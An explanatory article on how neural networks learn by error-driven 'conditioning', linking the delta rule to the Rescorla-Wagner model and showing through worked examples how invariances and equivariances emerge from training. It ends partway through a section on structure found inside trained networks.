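# Training neural networks by conditioning: how they learn invariances and attractors, and what this means for predicting and controlling them

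## What does it mean to condition a network instead of programming it?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, and adds up the results. In ordinary programming, a person works out what the machine should do and writes it as instructions. With a neural network, people supply examples and write a procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs score well.

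The word "conditioning" comes from the study of animals. Braun (2020), in *Lecture 9* of a course on theoretical neuroscience, uses it for learning by trial and error. In classical conditioning, the animal learns to expect a reward it receives passively, and in instrumental conditioning, it learns to obtain the reward by acting. Conditioning a network means shaping its behaviour through examples, errors and rewards instead of written rules.

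People can read a written rule, but it can fail in cases its writer did not foresee. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing described programming a machine for an operation as putting the right table of instructions into it. He also accepted that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation. For example, a driver whose rule is to stop at a red light and go at a green one may meet a faulty signal that shows both.

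### One training step

Suppose a courier firm wants to estimate how many hours a delivery round will take from two numbers: the distance x₁, in tens of kilometres, and the number of stops x₂. A programmer could write the rule by hand, allowing half an hour for every ten kilometres and a quarter of an hour for every stop. Anyone can read that rule, ask why a stop costs a quarter of an hour, and change it. A network with a single output unit computes the same kind of sum,

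ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

but nobody chooses the final values of w₁ and w₂. They begin at arbitrary values and training moves them.

Suppose the weights start at 0.5 and 0.25, and the first example is a ten-kilometre round with two stops that took two hours. The input is (1, 2), and the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1 hour. The correct answer y is 2, so the error y − ŷ is 1. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is half the squared error, L = ½(y − ŷ)², which is 0.5 here.

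The gradient is the list of slopes that measure how fast the loss would change as each weight changed. Calculus gives −(y − ŷ)x₁ = −1 for the first weight and −(y − ŷ)x₂ = −2 for the second. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and the second weight has twice the effect because its input was twice as large. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size, or learning rate, η of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 to 0.6 and the second by 0.2 to 0.45. The estimate for the same round is now 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 hours, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125.

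The procedure then does the same with other examples, often millions of times. The figure of 0.45 hours for a stop came from a starting value and one delivery round, not from anyone's judgement about stops. A different round would have produced a different figure.

A network this small can only weigh its inputs and add them up. Larger networks have layers of "hidden" units between input and output. The same step adjusts all of their weights, using the chain rule of calculus to pass the error backwards through the layers (back-propagation). LibreTexts' *New Powers of Old Networks* describes early work as split between powerful multilayer networks that people wired by hand and weaker networks without hidden units that people trained. According to Gluck and Bower's *From Conditioning to Category Learning* (1988), nobody had a plausible learning rule for multilayer networks for almost twenty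 years, and most scientists lost interest in them as models of learning until three groups independently found such a rule in the mid-1980s.

### Invariance, equivariance and attractors

Through repeated training steps, a network can acquire regularities that nobody wrote into it. One is invariance, where the output stays the same when the input changes in a given way. For example, phone camera software should still detect a face when the face moves to the left of the picture. In symbols, f(Tx) = f(x), where x is the input, f is the network and T is the change, here a shift. Another is equivariance, where the output changes in step with the input, or f(Tx) = T f(x). For example, the frame that the camera draws around the face should move left by the same amount as the face.

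An attractor is a state that a system returns to over time from nearby starting points. A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl rolls around and comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is the attractor, and the inside of the bowl is its basin of attraction, the set of starting points that end there. Hopfield networks are the classic example of networks that feed their own outputs back in as inputs. The activations of such networks (the values their units take while processing an input) can settle in a similar way.

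In an ordinary trained network, activations change with every new input, while weights change only when someone runs the training procedure.

### Turing's unorganised machines and his child machine

In 1948 Turing wrote a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, in which he defined "unorganised machines", suggested that the cortex of a human infant is one, and discussed how to educate them by rewards and punishments. In *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) write that he was probably the first to propose making a computer from simple, neuron-like units connected largely at random. Two of his three designs for unorganised machines were networks of this kind. Each unit had two inputs and two possible states, 0 and 1, and in one of the designs a trainer could organise the network by enabling some connections and disabling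 others.

The pleasure and pain inputs belonged to Turing's third design, the P-type machine. Copeland and Proudfoot describe it as a modified Turing machine (the abstract computer Turing defined in 1936) rather than a network, with an incomplete table of instructions and two extra input lines, one for reward and one for punishment. In their simplified example, the machine has five states. Each state has an outward action and needs a binary digit to determine the next state, but some of the digits are missing. When the machine reaches a state without one, it picks 0 or 1 at random and enters it as tentative. If the trainer applies pleasure, every tentative entry in the table becomes permanent, while pain erases them all and the machine has to guess again. The signal is blunt because it doesn't separate the entries that produced the behaviour the trainer was responding to from the rest.

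Turing organised such a machine into a universal computer on paper, after giving it an external memory. But the method required considerable intelligence from the trainer, and he called it "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was too unlike how people teach a child. He had no training procedure for his networks. Copeland and Proudfoot attribute this to the lack of weights, which Turing seems not to have considered. Weights can be adjusted in small steps that can converge smoothly on a solution, whereas a connection that is either on or off can only switch between the two. Farley and Clark, at MIT, ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network in 1954, the year Turing died.

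By 1950 Turing was arguing for teaching a machine partly because it would save labour. He wanted a machine that could pass for a human in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at this rate about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the program, if they threw nothing away. He proposed instead to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He defined reward and punishment purely by their effects. A punishment signal makes the events shortly before it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal makes the events that led to it more likely to recur. He noted that these definitions do not presuppose any feelings in the machine. A pupil taught only by rewards and punishments cannot receive more information than the number of them, so he also wanted "unemotional" channels, such as orders in a symbolic language.

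In the same paper Turing remarked that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computation, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. But even a programmed machine can be unpredictable to people who don't know its program. Turing had written a program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. When a machine is programmed, there is usually someone who knows how it works, but there may be no such person when a machine has learned its behaviour.

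### The same rule in animals and in networks

Turing defined reward but had no good formula for what a reward should change. Animal psychologists later proposed a formula for classical conditioning that has the same form as the training step above. In a typical conditioning experiment, a neutral stimulus such as a tone comes shortly before food, and after some repetitions the animal salivates at the tone. A 1969 experiment by Leon Kamin counted against the early assumption that animals link two stimuli simply because they occur together. Rats first received a foot shock after a light, then the same shock after the light and a tone together. They learned hardly anything about the tone compared with animals not previously trained with the light. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

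Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published their account of such results in 1972. Their rule gives the change in the associative strength V of one cue on one trial:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, explain the terms. λ is the highest strength that the reward or shock can support, and it depends on how large the reward or shock is. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial, which represents what the animal expects. α and β, both between 0 and 1, set the speed of learning. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the reward or shock. Pearce and Bouton regard the sum as by far the most important feature of the theory. Earlier theories had compared λ with the strength of each cue alone.

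The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had already published a learning rule for networks in 1960. The delta rule, as people now call it, is

Δw = η(y − ŷ)x

which is exactly the step that changed the courier network's weights. The terms of the two rules match as follows.

| Animal conditioning | Network | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| V | w | strength of the link from one cue or input to the prediction |
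| λ (0 if no reward comes) | y | the outcome |
| ΣV | ŷ | the prediction from everything present |
| λ − ΣV | y − ŷ | the error |
| αβ | η | the step size |
| cue present or absent | x = 1 or x = 0 | whether the link takes part in this trial |

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out the identity in 1981, and Gluck and Bower set out the substitutions that turn one formula into the other. The animal rule is slightly more general because it can have a different α for each cue and a different β for trials without reward. When the rates are equal, the two formulas are the same. The short online text *Rescorla Wagner* states the same result in optimisation terms, describing the animal rule as gradient descent, one trial at a time, on the squared difference between the actual and the expected reward.

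Blocking follows from the arithmetic. Suppose food has the value λ = 1 and αβ is 0.2. A light that has never come before food starts at V = 0. On the first trial the error is 1, so V rises to 0.2. On the second the error is 0.8, so V rises by 0.16 to 0.36. Each trial removes a fifth of the remaining error. After twenty trials V is 0.99, which we can round to 1, so the light now fully predicts the food.

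The experimenter now adds a tone with a starting strength of 0 and gives the food after the light and tone together. The prediction ΣV is 1 + 0 = 1, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, and the tone's strength changes by 0.2 × 0 = 0. The same holds on every later trial, so the animal never learns to associate the tone with food, even though the tone comes before food each time.

A second animal meets the light and tone together from the start. On the first trial, each cue gains 0.2 in strength. On the second, the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so each gains another 0.12, and the strengths keep rising until each reaches 0.5. Both animals then fully expect the food when light and tone come together, so an observer who watched only those trials could not tell them apart. When the tone comes alone, the second animal expects food at half strength and the first doesn't expect it at all.

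Networks of any depth show a version of blocking, because with a squared-error loss the slope for every weight contains the error as a factor, so no weight changes when the error is zero. The blocking is only approximate in real networks, where a new input usually starts with a small random weight instead of zero. A regularity can therefore be present in every training example without the network learning it. Whether the network learns it depends partly on what the network could already predict. If an earlier cue was a shortcut, a regularity that works in training but is not the one the trainers meant, it can block the cue they did mean.

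The sum in the rule also explains why, in a result Rescorla reported in 1968, animals learned about a tone only to the extent that shocks were more likely with it than without it. If the experimental box counts as a cue that is always present, shocks without the tone strengthen the box's association with shock, which then blocks learning about the tone. The animal learns how much a cue adds to the prediction, which can be nothing even when the cue and the shock often coincide.

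Gluck and Bower tested whether people learn by the same rule. University students read the charts of 250 invented patients, which showed which of four symptoms each patient had. They sorted the patients into two fictitious diseases, one far more common than the other, and got feedback after every guess. A network with the delta rule should overestimate how strongly the best symptom of the rare disease indicates that disease, and the students made this mistake in both experiments that tested for it.

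### Where the comparison fails

A network follows the delta rule because somebody programmed it to, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule is a hypothesis about how animals learn, and experiments contradict parts of it. Suppose a light predicts food, but the light together with a buzzer brings nothing. On the trials with the buzzer, λ is 0 and the error is negative, so the buzzer's strength falls below zero. The buzzer becomes a signal that food will not come, and animals do respond to it that way. By the same arithmetic, if a buzzer with a strength of −1 sounds repeatedly by itself, without food, its strength should drift back to zero, since the error is 0 − (−1) = 1. This drift does not happen, and Gluck and Bower list the false prediction among the rule's known failures.

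In 1959, well before the rule existed, Lubow and Moore had found another result that conflicts with it. Animals that have repeatedly met a stimulus with no consequence are slower to learn about it later. Under the rule, the early exposures should have no effect, because the animal expected nothing, nothing came, and the error was zero. Several later theories therefore let α vary with experience, as a measure of attention. In Nicholas Mackintosh's 1975 version, animals attend to good predictors and ignore poor ones. This also gives a rival explanation of blocking, which is that the animal attends little to the tone. Pearce and Bouton find evidence for both explanations and conclude that blocking probably has more than one cause.

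Despite these failures, most current theories of conditioning keep some principle of error correction like the one Rescorla and Wagner proposed, according to Pearce and Bouton. Miller, Barnet and Grahame (1995) report in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner Model* that equivalence to the model had become a benchmark for judging network models of learning. The comparison is useful for understanding the role of error in a network's learning, but it doesn't justify assuming that a network will generalise, forget or attend as a rat does. The exact match with the Rescorla-Wagner model also holds only for a network without hidden units, and a rat comes to the experiment with senses and habits that the experimenter didn't give it.

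### What people still program

Turing anticipated the objection that a machine cannot learn if fixed rules govern everything it does, because learning would change its rules. He answered that learning changes only more modest rules, which are valid only temporarily, and he suggested the US Constitution as a parallel. In a neural network, learning changes the weights. People still choose the architecture, loss, data and optimiser, and each choice limits or steers what the weights can become.

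A network's architecture, the arrangement of its units and connections, affects what it can learn. Suppose food follows a light alone and a tone alone, but never the two together, and the three kinds of trial are equally common. A network that only adds up its two weighted inputs cannot represent this, but one with hidden units can. Without hidden units, the weights that minimize squared error are ⅓ for each cue. The network then predicts ⅓ for either cue alone and ⅔ for both, so its prediction is highest in the one case where no food comes.

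The loss defines what counts as a good estimate. If three courier rounds with the same distance and number of stops took one, one and four hours, the estimate with the smallest total squared error is two hours, the average. The estimate with the smallest total absolute error is one hour, the middle value, which is correct for two of the three rounds. The programmer's choice of loss therefore determines which estimate the network learns from the same records.

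The optimiser turns gradients into changes to the weights. With a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the first training step above would have moved the estimate from 1 hour to 3.5 hours and raised the loss from 0.5 to 1.125. Finally, the data determine which errors can occur during training. If a firm keeps records only of city rounds, training has no examples with which to correct a bad estimate for the motorway.

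### How developers train language models

Developers of today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, use the same kind of training step on networks with billions of weights or more. In pre-training, the input is a stretch of text and the correct answer is the next word (or, more precisely, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). The network outputs a probability for every candidate, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word: 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, and 0.11 if it was 0.9. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically instructions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers. Human raters, a second network trained to imitate them, or an automatic check such as running a piece of code then scores each answer, and training shifts the weights to make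 better-scored answers more likely. Turing's limit on rewards applies here, because reinforcement learning often supplies a single score for a long piece of work, whereas pre-training supplies a correct answer for every word. After release, the weights usually stay fixed. A user's messages change the activations, which lets the model follow a conversation, but the network keeps nothing from the conversation unless the developers later train on a record of it.

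## How can training produce an invariance that nobody specified?

Suppose a small flat has two smoke detectors, one in the kitchen and one in the hall, and a network decides whether to sound the alarm. The input x₁ is 1 when the kitchen detector goes off and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is defined the same way for the hall detector. The alarm sounds when the network's output reaches 0.5. It shouldn't matter which detector goes off, so the output should stay the same if we swap x₁ and x₂.

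The network has the same form as the one in the courier example, with two weights, no hidden units and half the squared error as its loss:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The swap leaves its output unchanged exactly when w₁ = w₂. Neither the architecture nor the loss requires the two weights to be equal, and they start at arbitrary values. But gradient descent on suitable examples makes them equal.

### Why the weights become equal

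Suppose the training data contain every example together with its swapped copy, and both copies have the same correct answer. Each training step now uses the average over all the examples, written E[ ], instead of one example at a time. The two weights change by

Δw₁ = ηE[(y − ŷ)x₁] and Δw₂ = ηE[(y − ŷ)x₂].

Call the difference between the weights d = w₁ − w₂. Subtracting the second change from the first gives

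Δd = ηE[(y − ŷ)(x₁ − x₂)].

The part with the correct answer, y(x₁ − x₂), averages to zero. An example and its swapped copy have the same y, but x₁ − x₂ has the opposite sign in the copy, so the two cancel. For the part with the output, it helps to write ŷ in terms of the sum of the weights, s = w₁ + w₂, and their difference:

ŷ = ½s(x₁ + x₂) + ½d(x₁ − x₂)

Multiplying this by (x₁ − x₂) gives two terms. The first, ½s(x₁² − x₂²), also changes sign in the swapped copy and averages to zero. The second, ½d(x₁ − x₂)², is the same in both copies and remains. After step t, therefore,

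d(t+1) = d(t)(1 − ηE[(x₁ − x₂)²]/2).

If the inputs differ in at least some examples and the step size is small enough, the factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1. Each step then removes the same fraction of the remaining difference, so d decays to zero. The formula no longer contains the correct answers, so the speed of the decay depends only on the inputs and the step size.

In the two examples (1,0)→1 and (0,1)→1, either detector alone should produce an output of 1. Both give (x₁ − x₂)² = 1. With η = 0.2, the factor is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so d shrinks by a tenth at each step.

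| Step | w₁ (kitchen) | w₂ (hall) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.190 | 0.720 |
| 10 | 0.965 | 0.686 | 0.279 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.004 |

At the start, a fire in the hall would not have set off the alarm. From the sixth step on, it would, and after fifty steps the network responds almost identically whichever detector went off.

The cancellation depends on the condition about the answers. If the hall detector went off only when someone burned a candle, the examples would be (1,0)→1 and (0,1)→0. The first part would no longer cancel, so training would move the weights towards 1 and 0, making the network sensitive to the order.

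### When the data do not vary

Now suppose that every recorded fire set off both detectors, so the only example is (1,1)→1. This data set also contains the swapped copy of every example, because swapping the inputs of (1,1) changes nothing. But x₁ − x₂ is 0, so the factor is 1 and d never changes. If the weights start at 0.9 and 0.1, the output is already correct, so the loss is zero and training changes neither weight. If they start at 0.9 and 0.3, the output is 1.2, and training lowers both weights by the same amount until they reach 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves the difference at 0.6.

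After training on (1,1) alone, the network with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 still outputs 0.9 for (1,0) and 0.1 for (0,1). It gives the correct output for every recorded fire but would not sound the alarm if smoke reached only the hall. A network learns an invariance from data only along directions in which the data vary. Similarly, the two animals in the blocking example responded differently only when they heard the tone alone.

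*Implicitly Learned Invariance and Equivariance in Linear Regression* (Gideoni, 2023) proves the general form of this result for linear models. The weights split into a component that respects the symmetry and one that does not, like s and d here. The two evolve independently during training, and the asymmetric one decays exponentially if there is enough data.

Real data seldom contain exact swapped copies. They contain different fires, some in kitchens and some in halls, so the cancellation is only approximate. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks by Learning Invariant Representations* (2023) describes a simple case. A network with one hidden layer sorts randomly scattered points into two classes that depend on a point's position along only one of many directions. During training, the first layer of weights lines up with that direction. The part of the weights that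 points along the irrelevant directions shrinks as 1/√P, where P is the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. It never vanishes completely, because any finite sample contains some chance patterns. For EfficientNets, a family of much larger networks that recognise photographs, the paper reports a smaller decline in sensitivity as the data grow, and no comparably simple law.

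### Hidden units

Back-propagation gives each hidden unit a share of the output error, because the training data contain correct answers only for the output. If unit j acts on the output through a weight vⱼ, its share is (y − ŷ)vⱼ multiplied by the slope of the unit's response to its summed input. Each weight into the unit then changes by η times this share times the input it carries. For example, if the output is 0.3 too low, a unit with vⱼ = 2 and a slope of 1 gets a share of 0.6. A unit with vⱼ = 0 gets no share, so its incoming weights do not change. In deeper networks, the shares of all the units that a hidden unit feeds are each multiplied by the connecting weight and added together, and the sum is multiplied by the slope of the hidden unit's own response.

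The error therefore affects hidden units only through the output, so a network's output can be invariant even if none of its hidden units is. Suppose a network has to report how far apart two thermometer readings are, regardless of their order. Let hidden unit A compute x₁ − x₂ and hidden unit B compute x₂ − x₁, with negative results replaced by 0, and let the output be A + B. For readings of 3 and 1, A is 2 and B is 0. For 1 and 3, A is 0 and B is 2. Swapping the readings swaps the values of A and B but leaves the output at 2, so the hidden layer is equivariant and the output is invariant. The network could not have done this task if training had made the two weights into each hidden unit equal.

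Trained image networks seem to build invariance from separate pieces. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) examined which parts of the input drove the decisions of networks that had learned to classify transformed images correctly. Even with strong augmentation, the networks had learned a separate set of features for each transformation instead of one set for all of them. Each piece depends on the data that trained it, so the invariance may not hold beyond the training examples.

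The mathematical results are also weaker for networks with hidden units. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2026) extends the analysis to networks with several layers whose units only multiply and add. When the training data include rotated copies of the images, the weights on pixels that a rotation exchanges converge, as w₁ and w₂ did. For networks with non-linear units, the stronger guarantees apply to groups of networks rather than individual ones.

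The two-detector network shows why invariance is easier to get from a group of networks than from a single one. Suppose the starting weights are random, and (0.9, 0.1) is as likely as (0.1, 0.9). If the data contain the swapped copy of every example, two networks that start with these weights remain mirror images throughout training. After training on (1,1) alone, one outputs 0.9 for the kitchen detector and 0.1 for the hall detector, and the other outputs the reverse. Their average is 0.5 for either detector, so swapping the detectors doesn't change the average, even though it changes each network's output.

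*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves a result of this kind for ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. Its experiments used 1,000 trained networks. A random subset of 100 still did quite well on familiar kinds of images, but a subset of ten did much worse, especially on unfamiliar kinds. Developers usually release a single network, so the theorem has little bearing on what they release.

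### Data augmentation as averaging

A developer who wants an invariance can supply the missing variation through data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the examples with unchanged labels. An input's orbit is the set of all its transformed versions, including the original. The orbit of (1,0) under the swap is (1,0) and (0,1), and the orbit of a photograph under quarter turns has four members. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) shows that augmentation is equivalent to averaging over orbits, and that this reduces variance, which is how much a result depends on which examples happened to be in the data.

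In the detector example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a correct answer of 1, the loss is 0.005 on (1,0) and 0.405 on (0,1). If the records contain only one fire, the network looks nearly perfect if the fire was in the kitchen and very bad if it was in the hall. Averaging over the orbit gives 0.205 in both cases. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) generalizes this by splitting the variance of the measured loss into a part within orbits and a part across them. Augmentation removes all the variance within orbits but leaves the variance across them, because swapping can't produce a different kind of fire.

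The argument assumes that a transformed example is about as likely as the original and has the same label. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so rotating digits by 180 degrees while keeping their labels would train the network on wrong answers. Augmentation also specifies an invariance, since the developer decides that orientation shouldn't matter and conveys this through examples instead of a rule. But nobody specifies how the network will achieve the invariance.

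The newest measurements confirm that augmentation usually works on networks with no built-in symmetry. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) compared a network's activations before and after its inputs were rotated. Its score measures how well rotation preserves the pattern of similarities between the activations for different inputs, and a score of 1 means the pattern is unchanged. Exact equivariance requires a score of 1 if rotating the inputs only rotates or reflects the activations, but a score of 1 doesn't prove equivariance. In one test, on sets of points, the score's distance from 1 was 0.460 for an untrained network, 0.042 for a network trained without augmentation and 0.009 for one trained with it, so most of the improvement over the untrained network came from ordinary training on the task.

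Schlesinger and colleagues tested several architectures on six tasks, repeating each combination ten times. They found that augmentation raised the last layer's score on most tasks. The exception was colouring black-and-white photographs. They suggest that this task depends more on texture than on position, so the rotations may have added little.

Augmentation changes the earlier layers more for some transformations than for others. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, studied this in convolutional networks, which reuse their weights at every position in an image. Each channel of such a network produces a map of where some pattern occurs in the image. They transformed the image and checked whether some channel's new map matched an old map transformed in the same way. They measured the match by correlation rather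 than by cosine similarity, an older measure that gave higher scores to layers with larger average activations, whether or not those layers were more equivariant.

Bruintjes and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on three versions of a handwritten-digit task. The digits were upright in the first version and had random quarter turns in the other two. The network had to name only the digit in the second version, and both the digit and its turn in the third. The early and middle layers showed no significant difference in rotation equivariance across the three versions. This fits the thermometer example, because the answers constrained the output but left the hidden layers considerable freedom. However, each digit was turned only once, before training, so the network never saw the whole orbit of any digit.

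Another experiment, on small photographs, compared augmentations by their effect on translation equivariance, meaning equivariance to shifts. Random crops, which shift the picture, and RandAugment, which mixes many changes, both raised it from the middle layers onwards. Mirror images and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one photograph into another, did not. Neither shifts the whole picture, so neither supplies the variation that would teach the network to handle shifts.

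*SEIS* (2026) finds the same benefit in larger networks. In ResNet image networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers, augmentation strengthened invariance throughout the network and increased equivariance in the deeper layers.

### Continuity in time

An animal sees objects move, but it gets no labels telling it which images show the same object. Two images that reach its retina half a second apart usually do, with the object in a slightly different place or seen from a slightly different angle. A learner can therefore treat closeness in time as evidence that two images show the same object.

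Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, proposed a learning rule that uses this, and showed that a network could learn invariance to shifts on the retina from sequences of moving patterns. The rule is local, which means that a connection changes according to the activity at its two ends, without an error passed back from the output. Földiák's starting point was the older idea that a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. He replaced the receiving unit's present activity with a trace, a running average that fades over time. Rolls and Stringer (2006), in *Invariant visual object recognition*, give the rule in this form:

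Δwⱼ = αȳ(t)xⱼ, where ȳ(t) = (1 − τ)y(t) + τȳ(t−1)

Here α is the learning rate, y is the unit's activity, ȳ is the trace, and τ sets how slowly the trace fades.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 for a letter T on the left of the retina and a weight of 0 for a T on the right. Let α be 0.1 and τ be 0.5. When the T appears on the left, the unit's activity is 1 and its trace rises from 0 to 0.5. When the T moves to the right, the activity falls to 0 but the trace is still 0.25, so the weight for the right rises by 0.1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.025. After enough of these movements, the unit responds to the T on either side. Without the trace, the change would be 0.1 × 0 × 1 = 0, and the unit would keep responding only to the T on the left.

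In 1997, Wallis and Rolls reported tests of this rule in VisNet, a four-layer model of the visual cortex (as described by Rolls and Stringer). They moved a T, an L and a plus sign through a set of positions, one shape at a time. All three shapes consist of two bars, so the network had to learn how the bars fitted together, not just which bars were present. Units in the fourth layer came to respond to one shape in all its positions and to neither of the others. This happened with the trace rule but not with plain association. Further experiments produced units that recognised faces across positions and across views.

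The trace also links this kind of learning to the conditioning experiments in the previous section. According to Rolls and Stringer, VisNet's rule is equivalent to one that Sutton and Barto explored in 1981 to model timing in classical conditioning. If a tone stops before the food arrives, associating the two requires something that lasts from one to the other, such as a fading trace of earlier activity.

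The rule predicts that if a T on the left regularly turned into an L as it moved to the right, the unit would come to treat the two shapes as one object, because the arithmetic above would strengthen the connection from the L. *Learning and disrupting invariance in visual recognition with a temporal association rule* (2012) reports that several experiments had broken invariance as predicted, both in what people perceived and in the responses of single cells. This supports the idea that brains learn some invariances from timing, though other rules that depend on timing could produce the same result.

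The trace rule has trouble when an object appears in some positions more often than in others. Leveille and Hannagan, in *Learning Spatial Invariance with the Trace Rule in Nonuniform Distributions*, point out that a unit which pools the same feature from many positions is invariant only if its incoming weights are about equal. An object that is usually on the left strengthens the left connection more often, which makes the weights unequal. Gradient descent on labelled examples has less trouble because its weight changes depend on an error, which the trace rule lacks. If nine fires in ten were in the kitchen, w₂ would rise more slowly than w₁, but it would keep rising until the error for the hall was gone.

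Self-supervised learning, which takes its training signal from the data instead of human labels, often uses the same idea with gradient descent. Two neighbouring frames of a video, or two random crops of one photograph, form a pair, and the loss is lower when the network gives them similar outputs. For the detectors, the loss for the pair (1,0) and (0,1) would be half the squared difference between the two outputs, ½d². With η = 0.2, one step reduces d from 0.8 to 0.48. With more steps, the weights become equal, even though nobody specified the correct output.

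A network can also bring this loss to zero by giving the same output to every input, but such a network is useless. Contrastive methods prevent this collapse by adding a term that pushes the outputs for different photographs apart, and other methods prevent it in other ways. VisNet's units also need to inhibit their neighbours so that they don't all come to respond to the same thing. When the pairs come from video, the transformations come from the world, as they did for Földiák, whereas a developer who makes the pairs with crops and colour changes is choosing what the network should disregard.

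### Limits on the network

Some pressure towards invariance comes from weight decay rather than from the data. Many developers add a small penalty on large weights to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero. In the case of (1,1)→1, the penalty pulls harder on the weight of 0.9 than on the weight of 0.1, so it slowly shrinks the difference between them, which the data left unchanged. Both weights end near 0.5. The network then gives the same answer whichever single detector goes off, but that answer of about 0.5 comes from the penalty and not from any recorded fire.

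A small network may be under a similar pressure, because it has no room for a separate detector for each version of an object. Bruintjes and colleagues tested this idea by training WideResNet-40, a 40-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used one, two, four and eight times the network's basic number of channels per layer. The widest version had roughly 64 times as many weights as the narrowest, because the number of weights in a layer grows with the product of its input and output channels. The wider networks had less translation equivariance in their intermediate layers, but all the networks had about the same invariance in their final part.

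This result is more convincing because the wider networks scored lower on equivariance even though the measure should favor them. The score is based on the best match among all the channels in a layer, so a wider network has more chances to score high. However, convolution already provides most of the equivariance to shifts, so the experiment mainly shows how well networks of different widths preserve it. Bruintjes and colleagues infer that equivariant features arise from a need to compress, but they varied only the width and did not test that explanation separately.

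## Which regularities have been found inside trained networks?

In the example with two smoke detectors, the two weights are equal after training, which shows that the order of the inputs no longer matters. Larger networks have too many weights to read this way, so researchers look for patterns in the weights and activations, then test whether those patterns affect the output. In the four cases below, they found structure that was not in the training labels.

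### A family tree

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. The trees had identical shapes, each with twelve people in three generations. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to switch on the output unit of every person who fitted, in this case Colin's two aunts. The two trees contain 104 such facts, and Hinton used 100 of them for training.

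The input had one unit for each person and one for each relationship, so it did not encode that Colin was English, belonged to the youngest generation or had anything in common with his sister Charlotte. The 24 units for people fed into six hidden units, which had to represent everyone, and further hidden layers led to the output.

After 1,500 passes through the examples, Hinton inspected the weights from the input units representing people to these six hidden units. One hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded the person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

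These features lower the loss because they make one set of weights useful for many facts. For example, a mother is always one generation above her child, so if a hidden unit encodes the child's generation, later layers can use it to narrow down who the mother is for every child in both trees. Most of the units also ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had very similar codes. This made most of the code approximately invariant to swapping the two families. The nationality unit encoded which family the person belonged to, which the network needed to name someone from the right one.

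None of the six hidden units for the first person encoded that person's sex. Hinton explains that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is a woman no matter whose aunt she is. One of the six hidden units for relationships encoded the sex of the answer. The first person's sex would also have been useful if the questions had included "spouse". The network's features therefore reflected what was needed to answer the questions rather than everything that was true of the people.

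Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it each time on the four remaining facts. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight answers are a small sample, but a method that relied on direct correlations between people would have done very badly, because in training the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one.

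*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the same network and another small enough to check by hand. The small network has six inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units, and its output should be on only if the pattern is the same read forwards and backwards. After training, the weights into one hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. The symmetrical pattern 101101 gives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0, while 100010 gives 14.2 + 3.6 = 17.8. The other hidden unit has the same weights with opposite signs, so any asymmetrical pattern switches on one of the two, which then switches off the output. The sizes of the weights are roughly in the ratio 4:1:2, which nobody specified. With this ratio, only the mirror image of the first half can cancel the first half's contribution. The training data contained all 64 possible patterns,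 so this network shows how gradient descent can construct a mechanism but not whether the mechanism generalises.

### Filters like those of a convolutional network

A convolutional network is built to reuse the same weights across the image and to connect each hidden unit to only a small patch of it. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, asked whether a fully connected network, in which every hidden unit has its own weight for every pixel, could learn both properties.

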